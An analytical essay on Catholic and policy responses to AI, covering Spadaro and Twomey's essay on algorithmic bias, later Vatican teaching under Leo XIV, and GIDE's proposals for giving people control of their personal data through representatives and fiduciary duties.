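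The essay explains how bias arises better than Twomey did in 2018, when he named two causes, the code and the data. It adds the choice of which characteristics to include and, more importantly, the commercial and political interests that frame the problem. It also gives more attention to conscience. A long footnote quotes the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who wants AI ethics to rely less on checklists and more on personal virtue.

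The essay also combines two separate remarks by Stephen Hawking into one quotation. Spadaro and Twomey use it to support a warning that the servant could become the master. The first part expresses Hawking's fear that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization". The second, after an ellipsis, predicts that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster than humans could evolve. Spadaro and Twomey credit the whole quotation to a BBC report from December 2014, but only the second part is in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The first part comes from a speech in Lisbon in November 2017, which UPI (2017) reported. Twomey's brief had quoted the remarks separately and given the right source for each, so the error must have entered when someone reworked the material for the essay.

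Joining Hawking's two statements changes their meaning slightly. In 2014 he was talking about AI that could match or surpass humans, and he considered the primitive forms that already existed very useful. The combined version makes his prediction seem to apply to AI in general. It also omits his view in Lisbon that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But he warned about losing control of AI on both occasions, so the essay does not seriously misrepresent him.

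### Can ethical engineers change what AI is for?

The best argument against relying on engineers comes from Spadaro and Twomey themselves, who write that algorithms serve business models and concentrate on utility and profit, and that the owners of AI choose its questions. If so, someone else makes the most important decision before an engineer can act on conscience. If a lender orders a system to find people who will accept a loan at a very high interest rate, a conscientious engineer can test it for racial bias and protect the applicants' data, but the system will still find desperate people. If the engineer refuses the work, the lender can hire someone else.

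Engineers do have some power. Managers rarely look at which records go into the training data or how many good applicants a cut-off score will reject, so engineers often make these choices themselves. If the elite is as small as Spadaro and Twomey believe, its members are hard to replace and could achieve a lot by refusing together. That would take a union or a professional body, but the essay is about the mindsets of individuals. Posada's objection that ethical frameworks lack enforcement is even more serious here than for the G20 principles, because a personal conviction gives outsiders no text to cite.

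The best reply is that Spadaro and Twomey did not expect engineers to do this alone. They also call on the Church to take part in local, national and international debates about AI policy. Laws can change what an employer finds profitable, while engineers who care about the poor can notice harms that no legislator foresaw. In the lending example, a cap on interest rates would do what the engineer could not. The reply is good, but it would be more convincing if they had said which laws the Church should support, and Twomey's fourteen principles were an obvious place to start.

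### Later Church teaching

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a doctrinal note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a commentary also called *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican authorities had already said. Pope Leo XIV followed in 2026 with *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter of high authority). According to Sacred Heart University (2025), Leo had explained his choice of name by referring to AI and to Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum novarum* addressed the social question of the industrial age. Spadaro and Twomey had also appealed to *Rerum novarum*. This shared tradition is enough to explain why the later documents resemble their essay, so the resemblances are not evidence that the essay influenced them.

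Leo's views on work are closer to Twomey's brief than the essay's are. He wants algorithmic decisions about hiring, credit and services to be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". He says employers who introduce AI should take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and let them participate. He also discusses the people, often young women, who label data and moderate disturbing content for very low pay. Twomey overlooked these workers in both texts.

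Leo goes further on job losses than Twomey, who accepted that some jobs would disappear. Leo holds that protecting employment must be the general rule, and that higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs. This rule is hard to apply because he also welcomes technology that takes over dangerous or repetitive tasks, and such technology usually replaces workers.

In its 2025 note, the Vatican already warned that a few companies control mainstream AI and could use it to manipulate public opinion. It also feared that these companies, rather than the businesses that use AI, would keep the value it creates. Leo, too, appeals to developers to take seriously the values they build into their systems. But he thinks that improving the ethics of AI will not be enough while a small group decides what counts as ethical, which is an argument against evangelizing AI as a main strategy. He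 calls for open debate, strong laws and independent oversight.

This objection is deeper than the one about employers. Even if every engineer became a devout Catholic and every employer listened, a few hundred thousand people would still decide for billions who had no say and mostly do not share their faith. Leo also recalls John Paul II's idea of "structures of sin", systems that produce inequality almost automatically and not only through individuals' bad choices. Spadaro and Twomey could have used this idea in 2020, and it would have suited their account of business models better than an appeal to individuals.

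In discussing data, Leo shares Kelly and Twomey's concern for users in developing countries. He describes a new colonialism in which outsiders collect health and genetic data from poor regions, often in the name of aid or research, and gain power over who receives medicines and investment. He wants people to decide who uses data about them and for whose benefit, but he also wants societies to manage data as a shared good. These aims can conflict, for instance when a patient withholds a record that would help plan a region's healthcare, and Leo does not explain how to choose between them.

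The 2025 note emphasises that people seek truth together, in conversation and debate. Leo calls truth a common good and "not the property of those with power or influence", which is close to the essay's complaint about arbiters of truth. He is more specific than the essay about remedies, saying that platforms should be more open about how they select content and that societies need serious journalism and schools that teach people to check facts. He also admits that the Church has not always been honest about its own failings, and thanks the journalists who exposed abuse by its members.

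That admission weakens the essay's case for the Church as a guide. Spadaro and Twomey offer the Church's expertise to a society struggling with questions of truth, but anyone who objects to companies deciding what is true has a similar reason to be wary of a church doing so. Leo only partly avoids this difficulty, because he also believes in universal truths that conscience must accept. But people who reject the Church's authority can still support his practical proposals, which rely on letting others check what the powerful tell them.

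## Proposals since 2020 to give people control of their data

By 2020 the G20 had AI principles but no way to make companies follow them. In *Introductory Remarks on the Panel Discussion*, Twomey described the principles as necessarily broad and said regulation was now needed because many AI systems did not fully reflect them. Since then he and Snower have concentrated on personal data and how to give control of it to data subjects, the people it is about.

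### Third-party-funded digital barter

In *Humanistic Digital Governance*, Snower and Twomey (2020) start from the textbook idea that consumers steer a market by choosing what to pay for. A baker who makes bad bread, for example, loses money. Free apps work differently because their users pay nothing and someone else covers the cost, an arrangement Snower and Twomey call third-party-funded digital barter.

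Users give a provider their personal data and attention in exchange for a service such as search, email or a social network. Advertisers and political campaigns pay the provider, which uses the data to show their messages to the people most likely to respond. Advertisers recover their money when some of those people buy the product, while campaigns gain votes. Data brokers, which trade in information about people they have never dealt with, supply further details.

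The user and the funder want different things. Someone who opens a social network may want to see what her friends are doing and then leave, while the funder wants her to stay and to change her mind about something. The provider has a reason to side with the funder because that is where its income comes from.

Snower and Twomey trace most of the internet's problems to this conflict. Providers earn money from people's attention, and people attend most to threats and to opinions they already hold, so providers have a reason to show them plenty of both. The lack of a price, which Kelly and Twomey had already criticised, also makes the exchange likely to be unfair, since nothing ensures that the service is worth as much as the data. Finally, a network becomes more useful as more people join, and anyone who leaves loses their contacts and ratings. This gives the largest providers market power,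 which their stores of data reinforce.

The argument about manipulation is convincing, but barter explains market power less well. Telephone companies charged their customers and still became monopolies, so ending the barter would probably leave much of the providers' power intact. Snower and Twomey are also wrong to infer from the providers' wealth that users' data must be worth far more than the services they get. A search engine may be worth hundreds of euros a year to someone who could do nothing with her search history herself. Both she and the company would then gain from the exchange, though she may deserve a larger share.

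In 2020 Snower and Twomey compared users to slaves, and privacy law to a rule that owners must ask before entering their slaves' lodgings. By 2022 they preferred comparisons with serfs and farm animals. These comparisons all exaggerate, but they make the policy argument clear. Snower and Twomey think that privacy, competition and consumer laws treat symptoms, and that governments will keep having to catch up until users control the data.

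### Official, privy and collective data

Their plan divides personal data into three classes. One class, official data, is information that must be authenticated for legal transactions, such as a person's name, date of birth or professional qualifications. A government or another trusted body would authenticate it, but the person it describes would decide who could see it. Companies would have to get the data from this one authenticated record, even if they could find the same facts elsewhere.

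Privy data is other information about an individual. Snower and Twomey call it first-party data if the individual produces it, such as a photograph or a blog, and the individual would again set the terms. It is second-party data if someone else records or infers it, such as a shop's list of past purchases or a guess about a customer's personality. A company could hold second-party data but could use it only in the person's interests, as a doctor does with a patient's notes. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty.

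Collective data is data that the members of a group agree to share for a particular purpose, as when people with a rare disease might pool their medical histories for research. A legal body called a data commons would look after the data under policies that the members set, and its trustees would owe the members a fiduciary duty. Members could withdraw their data.

The boundaries between the categories of data are not settled. A phone's location is second-party data under Snower and Twomey's 2020 definitions, but first-party data in their 2021 T20 brief for Italy's G20 presidency, *Implementing Humanistic Digital Governance*. Under the 2020 definitions, a company could use the location without asking if this served the user, but under the 2021 brief it would have to negotiate.

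Three of the brief's four guidelines would give people control over official, privy and collective data. The fourth would reduce the imbalance of power between users and companies. Users would have a right to organise and bargain through representatives, and vulnerable users would get extra legal protection. Competition online would have to match competition offline, and auditors would check data brokers against common standards, much as they check company accounts.

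Snower and Twomey intend the single official record to make bargaining possible. A company needs a customer's official data to open an account, so a representative with a million clients could refuse to release their data until the company also accepted terms for their photographs and messages. But an advertising network often doesn't need a name, because it can recognise a phone or browser and build a profile around that. Snower and Twomey would close this loophole with legislation similar to the laws against tax evasion. They mention this only in a footnote, although without such legislation representatives would have little power over the ad networks and brokers that worry Snower and Twomey most.

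### One patient's data under both systems

Suppose a woman with diabetes sees a doctor and also logs her blood sugar in a free app. Her doctor already has a duty to use her medical notes for her benefit. The app's maker relies only on her agreement to terms she almost certainly did not read. Snower and Twomey cite a Norwegian estimate that the terms of an average consumer's apps total more than 250,000 words.

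The app contains a tracker from an advertising network. A broker combines the tracker's data with her shopping records and infers that she is diabetic. A supplement company pays to reach people like her, and she sees a pill advertised as a replacement for her medication. She does not know why she is seeing it, and she has no contract with the broker.

Under the proposed system, the app's maker would request her name from her official record. Her representative's terms would cover her readings, and might let the app warn her of a dangerous level but not share the data. The broker would have to show her its inference and could use it only for her benefit, so it couldn't sell it to the supplement company. Even a permitted advertisement might carry a notice that the network believes she has diabetes. She could also give her readings to a data commons run by a patients' association, which could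 license them to researchers. Little would change at the doctor's surgery, because Snower and Twomey based their rule on medical practice.

An advertisement for a good but overpriced glucose meter is harder to judge. Snower and Twomey want an objective test to stop companies from defining people's interests to suit themselves. They would base it on the European Convention on Human Rights and the law on professionals' duties to clients. Human rights law sets minimum standards, and an expensive meter would not breach them. Professional duties are stricter, but they suit people who work for the client. A bank uses data partly to decide against applicants, and it should be able to refuse a loan to someone who cannot repay it. Snower and Twomey allow exceptions in the public interest, such as reporting suspected abuse. Lending and insurance would probably need exceptions as well, and companies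 could interpret each one too broadly.

### GIDE's system and the 20-country survey

According to GIDE, the plan became its main project, and its membership had grown to more than 70 by April 2023. The New Institute in Hamburg and the Global Solutions Initiative supported it. Members have included trade unionists, internet engineers and the Vatican's Bishop Paul Tighe.

In March 2022 GIDE published its longest account of the plan, *Empowering Digital Citizens*. Its main addition was a technical system based on the one Twomey had coordinated at ICANN. Companies like those that sell web addresses would sign people up, ask about their preferences and negotiate for them. Separate registries would store the data and answer requests for it. Each transfer would carry a digital certificate stating the agreed terms, so an auditor could tell whether a company had obtained the data properly.

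GIDE expects storage to cost a dollar or less per person a year, and thinks the whole service could cost about as much as a take-away coffee. If that is $5 a year, a representative with a million clients would have about $4 million a year left after paying for storage. That would pay for a good team of negotiators, but not for terms tailored to each client. A representative with 20,000 clients would have $80,000 left and could hardly hire one expert.

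GIDE also applied the plan to AI. Developers would have to respect people's terms when collecting training data. A system trained on inferences about people would have to benefit those people and others like them, as well as the developer.

An Ipsos survey from November 2021 gives some evidence of what the public wants. It covered 14,519 internet users in 20 economies and was done for a team co-led by the GIDE member Fen Hampson. In *Global survey shows shrinking trust in the Internet* (2022), Ipsos reported that 63% said they trusted the internet, 11 points fewer than in 2019. Ipsos also asked how far new government policies in various areas would "improve or worsen your trust in the Internet" (*Global survey shows shrinking trust in Internet*, 2022). Of those surveyed, 62% said policies to let people control their data would improve their trust, and just under half said the same about regulating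 AI, a year before ChatGPT came out.

Twomey took the results as a sign of growing demand for control. But 65% of respondents said policies to protect their data would improve their trust, so ordinary protection, which GIDE considers inadequate, was at least as popular as control. The question did not mention representatives or costs. The survey shows that people are worried about their data, but gives little indication of whether they would want GIDE's system.

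### Appeals to the UN and the G20

The Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment (GIDE) next tried to influence the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. In *Making Humane Markets Work in the Digital Age*, it advised the UN to focus on who may have access to personal data, and on what terms, rather than debate who owns it. This is sensible because several people can have a reasonable claim to the same information, as a patient and her doctor do to her blood sugar readings. GIDE also asked for a general fiduciary duty and a right to skilled representation, and argued that neither would achieve much alone.

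The submission explains that AI makes the problem more urgent because machine learning can turn data that identifies nobody, such as some data from city sensors, into conclusions about particular people. Rules that protect only personal data would not cover this data when the sensors collect it. Snower and Twomey's classes face the same difficulty, since data can change class after a company has obtained it.

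In 2025 Snower and Twomey worked with Vicente Arias González, an associate of GIDE, on *Rebalancing Digital Markets*, which they submitted to South Africa's G20 presidency, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Call to Action*. They ask governments to accredit data advisers, who would negotiate for groups of people much as regulated financial advisers act for investors. They would also extend fiduciary duties to every organisation that controls or processes personal data. Their new argument is that data protection authorities have too many cases and too little money for effective enforcement, whereas people who had negotiated a contract could sue over a breach themselves.

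They do not explain how the advisers would earn money. An adviser who took a percentage of what companies paid would earn more by persuading clients to share more data, which is the conflict of interest the plan is supposed to remove. Fixed fees would avoid this, but someone else would have to pay the fees of clients who could not afford them.

There is little sign that the G20 took up the idea. Its digital economy group worked that year on inclusion, public digital infrastructure, small businesses and equitable AI, according to Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025). The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) opens with support for human rights and an inclusive digital future, which is compatible with almost any data policy. Other think tanks shared part of the diagnosis. The T20's *Catalysing Positive Digital Infrastructure Innovation* (2025)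 argues that consent-based laws such as the GDPR do not challenge the underlying structures of power.

No country appears to have adopted the whole plan, though some laws contain parts of it. Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people send the data that their bank holds to another accredited company. The EU's Data Governance Act regulates neutral intermediaries for sharing data, and organisations that collect it for the common good. GIDE welcomed both, but they are not evidence of its influence, because Australia legislated in 2019 and the European Commission proposed its act in November 2020, a month before Snower and Twomey's first paper.

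### Objections to personal control

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that data is so plentiful that it is almost worthless, and that the people who design networks create most of the value. Snower and Twomey reply that one employee's work is also negligible in a global supply chain, yet the employee still gets wages. This is a good argument for paying people something, but it does not show how much. GIDE puts online advertising in Europe at €69 billion in 2020, for 500 million people. That is €138 each, which has to cover the cost of running the services as well as any payment for data. Most people would receive a modest sum at best, so the stronger reason for bargaining is to limit what companies do with the data.

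A more serious problem is that one person's data reveals facts about others. GIDE itself cites a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on this effect, which economists call an externality. Suppose 90 out of 100 people with similar shopping habits tell an insurer whether they have diabetes. The insurer can then make a good guess about the other ten. Their silence no longer protects them much, so they may as well sell their data cheaply too. Because each seller ignores the harm to everyone else, people share too much data at too low a price.

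GIDE also cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose 2020 model produces outcomes close to the social optimum when users control their data. Users in the model weigh their privacy against the gains from selling their data, while firms tend to keep data from one another. But this reasoning works best when sellers risk only their own privacy, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that sellers also put other people's privacy at risk.

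GIDE responds that first-party data has no major externalities, and that data that does, such as records of Covid-19 infections, belongs in a commons. This division is too simple, because the diabetic woman's readings are first-party data and could still help a company make guesses about strangers. A commons could consider its members' interests, but the strangers would have no vote in it. The fiduciary duty handles this problem better. An insurer's guess about someone who has disclosed nothing is second-party data about her, so the insurer could not use it against her, no matter what data other people had sold.

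Controlling personal data could also become a chore, as responding to cookie notices already is. Under Snower and Twomey's proposal, a representative would negotiate for people, who could set rules in advance for what to accept or refuse instead of answering every request. GIDE suggests that specialist groups could write ready-made preferences, so that an HIV charity, for example, could advise on sharing HIV data. This would save a lot of effort, but many people would probably keep whatever default their representative chose. Representatives would then hold most of the power, which makes it more important to settle how they are paid.

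A market in data might also lead poor people, such as the mother on benefits whom Kelly and Twomey's definition of the poor overlooked, to sell privacy that richer people can afford to keep. GIDE is open to this objection because it says that individuals should decide how much privacy they want and what they want in return for it. It partly answers the objection by proposing collective bargaining, legal protection for vulnerable users, and a ban or strict limits on the use of some intimate knowledge. The ban would help most, because it would apply however badly someone needed the money. But it is an ordinary protective rule, and relying more on such rules would make the plan less dependent on a market.

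AI models that companies have already trained are even harder to deal with. If the woman withdrew her readings from a commons, researchers could no longer request them, but a model already trained on them would not change. Reliably removing their influence could mean retraining the model, and once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall every copy. GIDE's rules for training data offer no remedy. A fiduciary duty would at least limit what a company could do with conclusions it drew about her using an old model, since the duty governs how companies use data as well as how they obtain it.

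### Fiduciary duties and personal AI agents

Some AI agents now send email and make purchases through their users' accounts. Snower and Twomey's argument for a fiduciary duty could be extended to these agents, though they do not propose this themselves. The duty fits agents better than advertising networks, because a person who asks an agent to book a flight already expects it to act for her, as a human travel agent would. The company that provides the agent would owe her the duty. If an airline paid that company a commission, the company would have to disclose it and could not steer her to a worse flight.

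The duty would be less clear where other people are involved. An agent that reads her inbox also reads messages from her friends and colleagues, who never agreed to this. Using their messages to help her might harm them.

AI agents might also do the negotiating that GIDE wants to give to human representatives, at a price small groups could afford. But if the company that provides the agent also collects data for advertising or training, it would be on both sides of the negotiation. An accreditation scheme for data advisers would have to exclude such companies or make them separate the two businesses.
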